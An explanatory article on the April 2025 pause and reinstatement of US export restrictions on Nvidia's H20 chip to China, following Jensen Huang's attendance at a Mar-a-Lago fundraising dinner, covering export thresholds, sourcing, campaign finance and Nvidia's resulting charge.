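# Jensen Huang's Mar-a-Lago dinner and the paused restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip

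## The H20 chip and the plan to restrict its sale to China

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. In April 2025, the Trump administration paused a plan to restrict it after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's club in Florida. Feng and Allyn reported the pause for NPR in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Nvidia later disclosed that on April 9, the day the story appeared, the government had told it that H20 exports to China would need a license. People therefore still dispute whether the dinner changed the policy, delayed it or made no difference.

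### The rules of 2022 and 2023

An export control is a rule that forbids or limits sending a product to certain countries or buyers without government permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most controls on technology. It began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, arguing that the Chinese government would use them to modernize its military and extend surveillance.

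That first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips that both exceeded a ceiling on computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Those chips needed a license, and the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that the bureau would presume to deny licenses for China, with a narrow exception. In practice, the rule banned the sale of these chips to China.

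The second test let Nvidia keep selling in China. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and BIS had reasoned that slow links would limit such clusters. Nvidia cut the link speed of its flagship A100 and H100 chips to below 600 gigabytes per second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that BIS had relied too heavily on link speed and had underestimated how much a buyer could do by combining many weaker chips.

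BIS rewrote the test a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed and relied on two other quantities:

- Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.
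- Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. BIS added it so that buyers could not get around the first limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips.

For chips meant for data centers, the thresholds come to this:

| Total processing performance | Controlled if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any value |
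| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| under 1,600 | not controlled by this test |

Nvidia built the H20 to fit the third row. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the chip at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its 8-bit figure, 296 trillion, gives the same product. The total is 32 points, or a little over 1 percent, below the 2,400 line. It is still above 1,600, so the H20 also had to keep its density under 3.2, which at 2,368 points takes more than 740 square millimeters of silicon. A big chip with much of it switched off can meet that limit, because BIS counts the whole area of the logic silicon, including idle blocks. Working from a benchmark entry, Wccftech counted 78 active processor blocks out of 144 in the full design.

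Nvidia did this so quickly that it surprised specialists. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) published the plans in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on November 9, 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect, and wrote that Nvidia already had product samples. Because BIS no longer considered link speed, the H20 could have the fast links that the H800 lacked, at 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia instead cut the H20's computing power, which it had not done with the H800.

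Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in a speech quoted by CSIS that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line and it still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But she also said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, takes this to include the H20. The Biden administration left the chip on sale.

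### Why a slow chip can answer quickly

The H20 has much less computing power than the H100. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut for data full of zeros. BIS excludes the shortcut, which halves the figure to about 990 trillion.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |
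| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |

The bottom two rows matter most for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory into the processors. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so, and it sets a ceiling:

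tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. With a single user, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens per second, and the H20 to 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, and the H20's processors could handle some 2,100 tokens per second if memory could supply the parameters fast enough. The H20's 19 percent lead in this example comes entirely from bandwidth and is close to the "over 20%" advantage in inference that Patel and colleagues gave.

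That advantage has limits, which the people who quoted the 20 percent figure in Washington rarely mentioned. A data center serves many users at once, and a chip can fetch the parameters once for a whole batch of users. In the example above, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100 does so at nearly 300. Reading the user's prompt also favors the H100, because a chip can process all the words in parallel.

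Memory matters more when texts are long. Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, an essay calling for restrictions, that a model stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far, and that the chip must read this whole store again for each new token. Every user has a separate store, so batching does not reduce the memory reads per user. Somala estimates that chips use about 10 percent of their computing power while generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. He adds that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had found a way to shrink the store by more than 90 percent, which makes computation the limit again for short and medium texts. The H20 could therefore beat the H100 at some inference, mostly with long texts or few users, but was far behind it for training.

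### The pressure to restrict it

The 2023 thresholds were set when training was the main worry. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that rivaled leading American ones. Such models write out long chains of intermediate text before they answer, a task the H20 handles well, and Chinese demand for the chip jumped.

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House select committee on China alleged that DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of the H20, according to BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*. There is little evidence that the H20 was used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, according to CSIS (2025). Feng and Allyn say only that H20s were among the chips the company used. On this evidence, R1 is mainly an example of the consequences of restricting a chip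 late, and it is relevant to the H20 by analogy.

Warren and Hawley (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, were more careful when they wrote jointly on February 3 to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. They named the H800 and possibly the H100 as DeepSeek's training chips. They asked for limits on the H20 instead because, they argued, computing power for running models had become at least as important as power for training them, and would decide how fast China could put AI to military use. Lutnick had already told senators at his confirmation hearing that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us," according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025).

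In December 2024, BIS had barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives chips like the H20 their speed, but it had not barred chips with that memory already built in. A Chinese company could therefore still get 96 gigabytes of it by buying an H20. Biden officials never finalized limits on the chips themselves, according to *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), a press release from Warren's side of the Senate Banking Committee.

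Chinese companies could see a restriction coming. According to the trade publication DCD, the first report that the Trump administration was considering one appeared in January 2025, and a report of surging orders from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance followed in February. In early April the technology news site The Information put the total for the first three months of the year at $16 billion. Feng and Allyn describe this as chips purchased. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress that argues for a ban, treats it as orders still to be shipped, and Warren also wrote of orders. The difference matters because a new rule could stop only chips that had not yet been delivered. At roughly $12,000 a chip, $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s, which the Institute for Progress estimated would more than double the number in China.

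### The arguments over selling it

Supporters of a restriction cited the limited quality and supply of China's own chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Feng and Allyn that H20s were "better than many, perhaps most, of China's homegrown chips" and that China could not make as many chips as it needed.

The claim about quality is the weaker of the two. Huawei's best chip of the period, the Ascend 910C, has a total processing performance of 12,032, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a news explainer. That is five times the H20's score on the measure BIS uses. But the 910C has lower memory bandwidth than the H20, at 3.2 terabytes per second, and Chinese developers prefer to work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments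 to China* points out.

The supporters had a strong argument about quantity. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of an older chip in 2025, according to Somala, while Chinese firms had ordered more than three times that many H20s in a single quarter. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei depended on a stockpile of foreign memory and on silicon it had obtained through shell companies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for about a million 910Cs.

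The Institute for Progress also argued that many of the sales were probably illegal already. A separate rule forbids exporting even less powerful chips to China for a "supercomputer," which BIS defines as 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) of 32-bit arithmetic in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that level, so the buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 sites to comply. But it used the chip's speed in a reduced-precision format. At the H20's slower speed for full 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is closer to 4,500 chips and the number of sites about 290, which is still very unlike how companies build data centers.

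The case for restriction depends on China being unable to replace the missing chips for some years, and on the lost inference capacity hampering the uses that Washington fears. The first condition is well supported. The second rests mostly on reasoning about how AI is developed. Companies now use running models to generate training data and improve other models, so a shortage would slow research as well as services. Warren and Hawley assert the military connection but don't estimate its size.

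Huang countered that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and speed up China's effort to do without American chips. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later made a similar argument in an interview that Semafor quotes: "If China's not buying chips from us, then they're innovating and making their own ..." On this view, sales to China fund Nvidia's research and keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, while a ban gives Huawei customers who would never otherwise have chosen it.

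This argument holds only if Huawei is short of customers. If it is short of parts instead, it will sell everything it makes whether or not the H20 is on the market, and a ban leaves China with fewer chips. The evidence suggests that Huawei is short of parts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

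Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. A guaranteed home market can pay for factories that take years to build, and software written for Huawei's chips will outlast any shortage. But the long-term argument also depends on H20 sales weakening China's determination to build its own industry, which is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates Beijing's national chip policy to 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, and notes that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own firms catch up. Even if H20 sales continued, Beijing could end Nvidia's hold on Chinese customers.

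Some critics of the controls went further and took DeepSeek as proof that limits on computing power do not work, since clever algorithms can make up for weak hardware. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, makes a similar argument. But DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had sold before BIS closed the gap, so R1 is not evidence of what the company would have done without them. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's own chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

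## The dinner of April 4, 2025 and the reported pause

Huang had a chance to argue against a ban in person on April 4, 2025, when he attended a fundraising dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, organized the dinner. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise unlimited sums but may not give them to candidates.

### The MAGA Inc. dinners

Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* (2025), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, lists five dinners that Trump hosted for MAGA Inc. that spring:

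| Date | Place | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Mar-a-Lago | $1 million |
| March 15 | Mar-a-Lago | $1 million |
| April 4 | Mar-a-Lago | $1 million |
| April 24 | Trump's golf club in Virginia | $1 million |
| May 5 ("Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner") | Trump's golf club in Virginia | $1.5 million |

The invitation to the March 1 dinner offered "a candlelight dinner featuring special guest President Donald J. Trump," with places going to whoever replied first. It appears in Public Citizen's *White House, Trump Should Release Million Dollar-a-Plate Candlelight Dinner Guest List* (2025), along with the White House calendar entry, which listed the event as closed to the press. Business leaders could dine with Trump alone for $5 million, according to Wired reporting that Christensen summarizes for the news site Florida Bulldog. The group dinners continued into the autumn, still at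 $1 million a plate. The Washington Examiner's *Trump to speak at $1 million-per-plate Mar-a-Lago candlelight dinner* describes an invitation for October 17.

There is no public guest list, so the evidence that Huang attended comes from the press. On Wednesday, April 9, Feng and Allyn reported that he had been at a dinner the previous Friday, and April 4 is the only date on Public Citizen's list that fits. They stated his attendance as fact and did not name a source for it.

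Huang had already met Trump without a fundraiser, at the White House on January 31, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (2025). The dinner therefore did not give him access he had previously lacked, but it came at a useful time, days before the H20 restrictions were due.

### What NPR's sources said

NPR's story contains several claims, and the support for them varies:

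| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| After the dinner, the White House put the planned H20 restrictions on hold | Two people with knowledge of the plan |
| Officials had worked on the restrictions for months and could have imposed them that week | The same two people |
| The change came after Nvidia promised new US investment in AI data centers | One of the two |
| A lack of staff at BIS had helped to delay the rule | A third person, familiar with the agency |

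All three people spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to talk publicly. Readers therefore can't tell how close the first two were to the decision, or whether they had opposed it. An official who wanted the restrictions would have had a reason to draw attention to the dinner.

Feng and Allyn wrote that the reversal followed the dinner, but not that the dinner caused it. They could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to their questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

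Other outlets soon left out these qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *Trump reportedly suspends Nvidia H20 export ban plan after $1 million dinner* described a "tête-à-tête" during which Huang promised to invest in American AI infrastructure, and credited this to NPR. But NPR's source had said only that Nvidia made the promise to the administration, without saying when or to whom.

### The conversation and the $500 billion pledge

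The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner, told him that H20 sales posed no security threat, and offered up to $500 billion of investment in the United States. If the Journal is right, Huang made his case to the one person who could overrule the Commerce Department and also offered him something he wanted.

The figure matches Nvidia's April 14 announcement, ten days after the dinner, of plans for American manufacturing worth up to $500 billion. In *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy*, Goldman (2025) identifies this as the promise that reportedly preceded the reversal on the H20. She writes that Nvidia had commissioned more than a million square feet of space to build and test its Blackwell chips in Arizona and AI supercomputers in Texas.

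Nvidia announced that it planned, with its manufacturing partners, to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. The word "investment" overstates this, because the figure is the value of goods Nvidia expected to sell, mostly to American cloud companies, rather than money it committed to spend. It comes to $125 billion a year, slightly less than Nvidia's entire revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The plan was also for factories that would make equipment for data centers, whereas NPR's source had spoken of the data centers themselves.

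Nvidia probably did not draw up the factory plan for the sake of the H20 either. A company can hardly find partners and commission a million square feet of factory space in ten days, so most of the work must have come before the dinner. Tariffs gave Nvidia another reason to please the White House. Trump had announced broad tariffs on April 2 and was moving toward tariffs on semiconductors, and Goldman describes Huang as seeking a deal to soften their effect on his company. At the dinner, Huang could have offered Trump credit for a project Nvidia was going to pursue anyway.

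### Whether Huang or Nvidia paid

Many accounts state that Huang paid for his seat. *Jensen Huang*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, reports that he paid $1 million to dine with Trump. NPR reported the price of the dinner and that Huang attended, but not that he paid.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) covers January through June and lists neither Nvidia nor Jensen Huang. The listed receipts add up to within $200 of the $176.9 million the committee reported raising, so that total cannot include an unlisted $1 million payment.

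The filing lists a $1 million donation dated April 4, the day of the dinner, from Matt Huang. He is a co-founder of the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm and is not Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Four other $1 million donations, dated April 2 to April 4, came from the investor Timothy Draper, the blockchain company Ava Labs, a medical technology trade association and a Florida businesswoman named Elizabeth Fago. The filing does not connect payments to events, so it doesn't show which of these donors, if any, were paying for a seat. It also lists a $1 million donation in January from Nvidia's rival AMD.

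The filing does not prove that nobody paid for Huang. Its limits are these:

- It ends on June 30. MAGA Inc. raised more than $102 million in the second half of the year, according to Schouten (2026), in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, and a late payment would fall in that period.
- A donor can give through a company with an unfamiliar name. MAGA Inc. generally reported the person behind such a company, as it did when the owner of the burger chain In-N-Out gave $2 million through a firm called Alpha Foxtrot. The disclosure depends on the donor supplying the name.
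- Some of the money came from a group that does not reveal its donors. Securing American Greatness, which supported Trump's 2024 campaign, gave MAGA Inc. $13.75 million on June 30 and more than $21 million over the whole year, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

A payment could have escaped notice in any of these ways, but there is no evidence that Nvidia or Huang used them. Huang may equally have come as a guest of Trump or of another donor. Nvidia has made no known public statement on the matter. The company has supported Trump's projects in other ways. The Revolving Door Project reports that it donated to his inaugural fund, and NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Huang confirmed to reporters that Nvidia was contributing to the White House ballroom. The available evidence shows that Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner but does not prove that he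 paid $1 million.

### Whether the dinner caused the pause

The argument that the dinner led to the pause rests mainly on timing. According to NPR's two main sources, people who followed the issue expected tight controls on the H20 until the dinner, and the White House stopped the plan afterward. In the Journal's account, Huang addressed the security objection directly, which could explain how the dinner led to the pause. But the sources do not describe Trump giving an order, and nobody has published a document that records the pause or the reason for it.

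The investment pledge is often presented as an alternative to the dinner in explaining the pause. If Huang made the pledge at the dinner, as the Journal reported, the two explanations are the same, and the remaining question is whether Trump cared more about the pledge or the security argument. If Nvidia made it through other officials, as NPR's wording allows, the White House might have paused the plan without the dinner. NPR had only one source for the link between the pledge and the pause, so the evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence for the pause itself.

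Delays at BIS are a weaker explanation. The agency had lost senior staff in February, including its most experienced export-control official, which could help explain why a restriction under discussion since January had not appeared by April. It does not explain why officials would halt a rule that was ready, and preferring this explanation requires doubting the two sources who said the rule could have taken effect that week. The staff losses could, however, have made a pause easier to obtain, since fewer experienced people were left to object.

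The tariff dispute could have given the White House a reason either to pause the H20 restrictions or to impose them. Laptop Mag's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia will 'continue serving the Chinese market' despite tariffs* counts Nvidia among the companies that lost the most market value after Trump's announcement of April 2, and the falling shares gave the administration a reason to avoid causing further losses. It might also have wanted to keep the H20 in reserve for talks with Beijing. But NPR's sources had expected the trade war to bring restrictions on the chip, as further pressure on China. Neither NPR nor Goldman reports that officials delayed the rule because of tariffs, so this explanation is plausible but has no direct support.

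Huang's appeal to Trump, strengthened by the pledge, most likely helped win a short delay. The two sources agree on the order of events, and the Journal's later report is consistent with what they said. The evidence does not support the claim that a $1 million payment bought the delay. Any pause was brief, since the government told Nvidia of the license requirement on April 9, at most five days after the dinner.

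### Warren's letter and the White House's mixed signals

On April 14, before the public knew of that notice, Senator Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and asked him to go ahead with the restrictions at once. The Senate Banking Committee release about her letter referred to a "Nvidia Backroom Deal" and said Huang made his promise of data centers at the dinner itself, which NPR had not reported.

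Warren mainly argued that continued H20 exports would undermine the pledge by producing "more data centers for the PRC, less for the United States." American startups were reporting chip shortages, and Nvidia had sold out of Blackwell processors through the end of 2025, while Chinese companies were ordering H20s in bulk. Her argument is sound if making H20s takes up factory capacity or memory that Nvidia could otherwise use for chips sold at home. Otherwise, stopping the exports would keep chips from China without giving American startups more.

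On the day of Warren's letter, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, also called for "strict and simple export controls" in a speech. Goldman contrasted this with the reported pause and quoted Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, who said the administration was "sending mixed signals, depending on the day or the time of the day." But Kratsios's speech was consistent with the notice the government had already given Nvidia in private.

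Warren brought up the dinner again in 2026, after Huang had declined to testify at a public hearing on AI. She complained that he had found time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" but not for Congress, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). She gave the price of the dinner but did not accuse Huang of paying it.

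### Paid access and bribery

US law allows much of what critics of the dinners object to. NOTUS explains that super PACs have been able to raise unlimited sums since shortly after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Court reasoned that spending independent of a candidate does not give rise to corruption, and added that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." FEC guidance allows a federal officeholder to appear as a special guest at a super PAC's fundraiser if he does not personally ask any donor for more than $5,000.

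Jon Golinger of Public Citizen argued that such a dinner "demolishes the fiction of independent expenditures." His objection to the Court's reasoning is serious, because donors who pay to sit with the president are dealing with him as well as with an independent group, but it does not make the dinners illegal.

Bribery requires an exchange. The federal statute makes it a crime to corruptly offer or give something of value to an official in order to influence an official act. The money need not go to the official, so a payment to a super PAC can qualify. Two Supreme Court decisions narrow what prosecutors can charge:

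- In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), an extortion case, the Court held that a campaign contribution becomes a crime only if the official takes it in return for an explicit promise to act. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to bribery.
- In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act."

A donor can legally pay $1 million for a seat and use the evening to lobby the president. The same payment would be a bribe if the donor made it in return for a promise to stop an export rule, because stopping a rule is an official act. An offer to build factories is harder to treat as a bribe under the statute, because its benefits go to workers, suppliers and the company itself, and governments routinely bargain with companies over investment.

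MAGA Inc. recorded $1 million from Fago on April 3, and 20 days later Trump pardoned her son, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, according to Christensen. She had reportedly spoken to Trump at a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to The Independent. Even with that timing, a prosecutor would need evidence that the payment and the pardon were part of an agreement. In Huang's case, there is no record of a payment.

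## The license requirement and Nvidia's charge

Nvidia publicly disclosed on Tuesday, April 15, that the H20 now needed an export license. The disclosure came in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing companies use to tell investors about important events. The filing's dates are better evidence than the anonymous accounts of the pause, because misleading investors in such a filing breaks securities law.

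| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 | Huang attends the dinner at Mar-a-Lago |
| Wednesday 9 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a license; NPR reports that the plan is on hold |
| Monday 14 | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement will last for "the indefinite future"; Nvidia announces its $500 billion US production plan |
| Tuesday 15 | Nvidia discloses the requirement, and the Commerce Department confirms it |

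The notice has the same date as NPR's report, so the pause lasted at most five days after the dinner. The pause may not have delayed the restriction at all. NPR's sources had said the restriction was ready to take effect "as soon as this week," and the notice reached Nvidia that week.

Few people outside the government and Nvidia knew about the license requirement. Warren's letter, dated April 15 in the copy published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), still treats the plan as paused, although that committee oversees export controls. Nvidia also did not warn at least some of its major Chinese customers, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express.

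### How a letter can restrict a product

BIS restricted AI chips in 2022 and 2023 by publishing rules. It can also tell a single company by letter that a product the company has been shipping without a license now needs one. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) describes such letters as a way to put individual companies on notice. *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, concluded that BIS appeared to have used them here, probably to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked out a new policy.

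Nvidia did not name the legal basis in its filing, but the reason it gave, a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, matches one regulation closely. Under BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the procedure is short:

- BIS may require a license for a specific export if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that the product will go to one of several listed uses. Supercomputers in China are among them.
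- One official, the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, can give or authorize the notice. It can be oral if a written one follows within two working days.
- BIS presumes that it will deny applications for China. It reviews some case by case, for example where a foreign-made product outside the regulation does the same job.

BIS does not have to publish the notice or ask for comments. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, complained in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had no grace period to sell its inventory. If BIS did rely on this regulation, it read its powers broadly, because the text refers to exports "to a certain end-user," whereas the notice to Nvidia applied to every buyer in China.

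The regulation may also explain why the government talked about supercomputers. It let BIS act by letter on the basis of a supercomputer risk, whereas the campaign against the H20 had been mostly about inference, which is not one of the listed uses.

The concern still had some basis. Nellis and Freifeld explained for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the H20 connects to memory and other chips at high speed, which makes it useful in a supercomputer even though each chip calculates slowly. They also quoted the Institute for Progress, which said Tencent was probably breaking the existing supercomputer rule with H20s at a site for training a large model.

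### What the notice covered

The license requirement applied to the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia had met the October 2023 thresholds by cutting computing power, but it could not avoid this requirement by cutting computing power further.

The license requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having H20s delivered to a data center in Malaysia.

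In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer said that some recipients found the letters from BIS unfair because their competitors did not always get one. This time AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got one too. The Commerce Department said the new requirement also applied to AMD's MI308, an AI chip sold in China, and to equivalent chips. AMD planned to apply for licenses but warned that it might not get any, according to NBC Miami (2025).

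Nvidia treated the license requirement as a ban from the start, and Huang later called it one. Formally, the government could still grant licenses, though Nellis and Freifeld noted that nobody knew how many it would grant, if any.

### How the notice fits with NPR's report

The White House could have paused the plan after the dinner and revived it a few days later without NPR's sources knowing. This is easy to believe, since only a handful of officials need to be involved in sending a letter to one company, and Nvidia kept quiet for six days. The pause could also have ended on April 9. Nvidia did not say what time it received the notice, so NPR's story may have been accurate when it appeared.

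Another possibility is that officials were divided and the White House never firmly decided to stop. The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions* (2025) suggests that the episode began with "a spur of the moment comment from the president." Some officials could have taken such a comment as an order while others went on preparing the notice. The April 14 message fits this reading. If the government told Nvidia only then that the requirement was indefinite, it may not have settled the matter on April 9. But officials might equally have been following a routine of giving notice first and filling in the details later.

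The sources may also have meant a published rule rather than the letter. The staff shortage at BIS would have delayed a rule, which takes many people to draft and review. The White House could have shelved that rule while BIS sent letters to Nvidia and AMD. In that case, NPR described the plan correctly, but readers were wrong to conclude that the H20 was safe from restrictions.

The administration dismissed NPR's April 9 report as "fake news," according to The Diplomat. That the report was false is the least convincing explanation, because the White House had not answered NPR's questions before publication and the Journal later also reported that Huang won Trump over at the dinner. The evidence best fits a real but short pause that ended before NPR's sources knew, though this is hard to distinguish from a dispute among officials.

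### Musk's reported intervention

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huang's success did not last because Elon Musk and national security officials persuaded Trump after the dinner to go ahead with the restriction. Musk was advising Trump at the time. He also ran xAI, an AI company that competes with DeepSeek and buys Nvidia's equipment, so he stood to gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

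The Journal is the only source for Musk's role. Nellis and Freifeld and The Diplomat did not mention him in April, and neither did the Bloomberg report *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025). No public document records his advice. His business interest makes the story plausible but does not prove that he intervened, and he could also have opposed the sales on security grounds.

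The part about security officials has more support. Tam and Tam recall that Lutnick had promised to be "very strong" on chip controls. In January, the leaders of the House committee on China had pressed the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, to act on the H20. When the Commerce Department confirmed the requirement, its spokesperson said it was carrying out "the President's directive to safeguard our national and economic security." That suggests Trump approved, although officials often use such phrases. But The Diplomat points out that the administration had just dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, which left one fewer official to argue for restrictions.

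The restriction was already prepared, so whoever spoke to Trump only had to persuade him to end the pause.

### The charge and the lost sales

Nvidia warned on April 15 that the requirement would lead to a charge of up to about $5.5 billion in the quarter ending April 27. A charge is a cost a company books when assets such as inventory lose value or commitments become useless. Nvidia had H20s and parts in stock, and it had promised to buy more from its suppliers to fill Chinese orders. It said there was no market for the chip outside China.

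Nvidia (2025) reported on May 28 that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Kress said it was smaller than expected because the company was able to reuse some materials.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charge expected on April 15 | up to about $5.5 billion |
| Charge booked for the quarter | $4.5 billion |
| H20 sales in the quarter, all before the cutoff on April 9 | $4.6 billion |
| H20 sales that Nvidia could not ship in the quarter | $2.5 billion |
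| H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | about $8 billion |

The charge and the $4.6 billion of sales are nearly equal by coincidence. The $4.6 billion came from chips that Nvidia had delivered, and it kept the money.

Lost revenue differs from the charge, and adding the two together counts some chips twice. Suppose an H20 cost Nvidia $4,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000. A sale would have brought a profit of $8,000. If Nvidia cannot sell the chip and writes it off, it loses $4,000. The difference is $12,000, which equals the lost revenue and already includes the $4,000 write-off.

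The figures also imply that most of the $16 billion of H20s reported for the first three months of 2025 were orders Nvidia had yet to ship, rather than deliveries. Nvidia's completed sales, its blocked sales and the sales it expected to lose in the next quarter add up to $15.1 billion, although the periods don't match exactly and Kress said there were further orders beyond those. At roughly $12,000 a chip, the $10.5 billion of sales that were blocked or expected to be lost comes to about 875,000 H20s.

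Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days of the quarter before April 9, or about $64 million a day. At that rate, a five-day pause would have been worth roughly $320 million in sales, or about 27,000 chips. The figure would be higher if Nvidia shipped faster than usual in those days, and zero if the restriction was never due before April 9. Either way, it is small compared with the sales that the notice stopped.

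Kress said that Nvidia was losing access to a Chinese market that would grow to nearly $50 billion. That figure was a forecast of the market's size rather than Nvidia's loss that spring, and it came from a company that wanted the restriction lifted.

Nvidia could absorb the charge. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69 percent from a year earlier, and its net profit was $18.8 billion. The charge cut its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, from 71.3 to 61.0 percent, and its adjusted earnings from 96 to 81 cents a share. AMD booked about $800 million in charges over the MI308 (AMD, 2025) and had an operating loss of $134 million in its second quarter.

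### The market reaction and Huang's trip to Beijing

Nvidia's shares fell by 6 to 7 percent in after-hours trading on April 15, and AMD's fell by 7 to 8 percent. Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* that the losses spread to Asia the next day. Nvidia's manufacturer TSMC fell 2.5 percent, and the memory maker SK Hynix fell 3.9 percent.

Nvidia had about 24.4 billion shares, then priced at more than $100 each, so a 6 percent fall took more than $140 billion off its value, over 25 times the charge it had announced. Investors were evidently worried about future sales in China and further restrictions as well as the unsold inventory. They had calmed down by the May results. Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) quoted one analyst who thought demand for AI and shipments of the new Blackwell chips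 were "all that investors care about."

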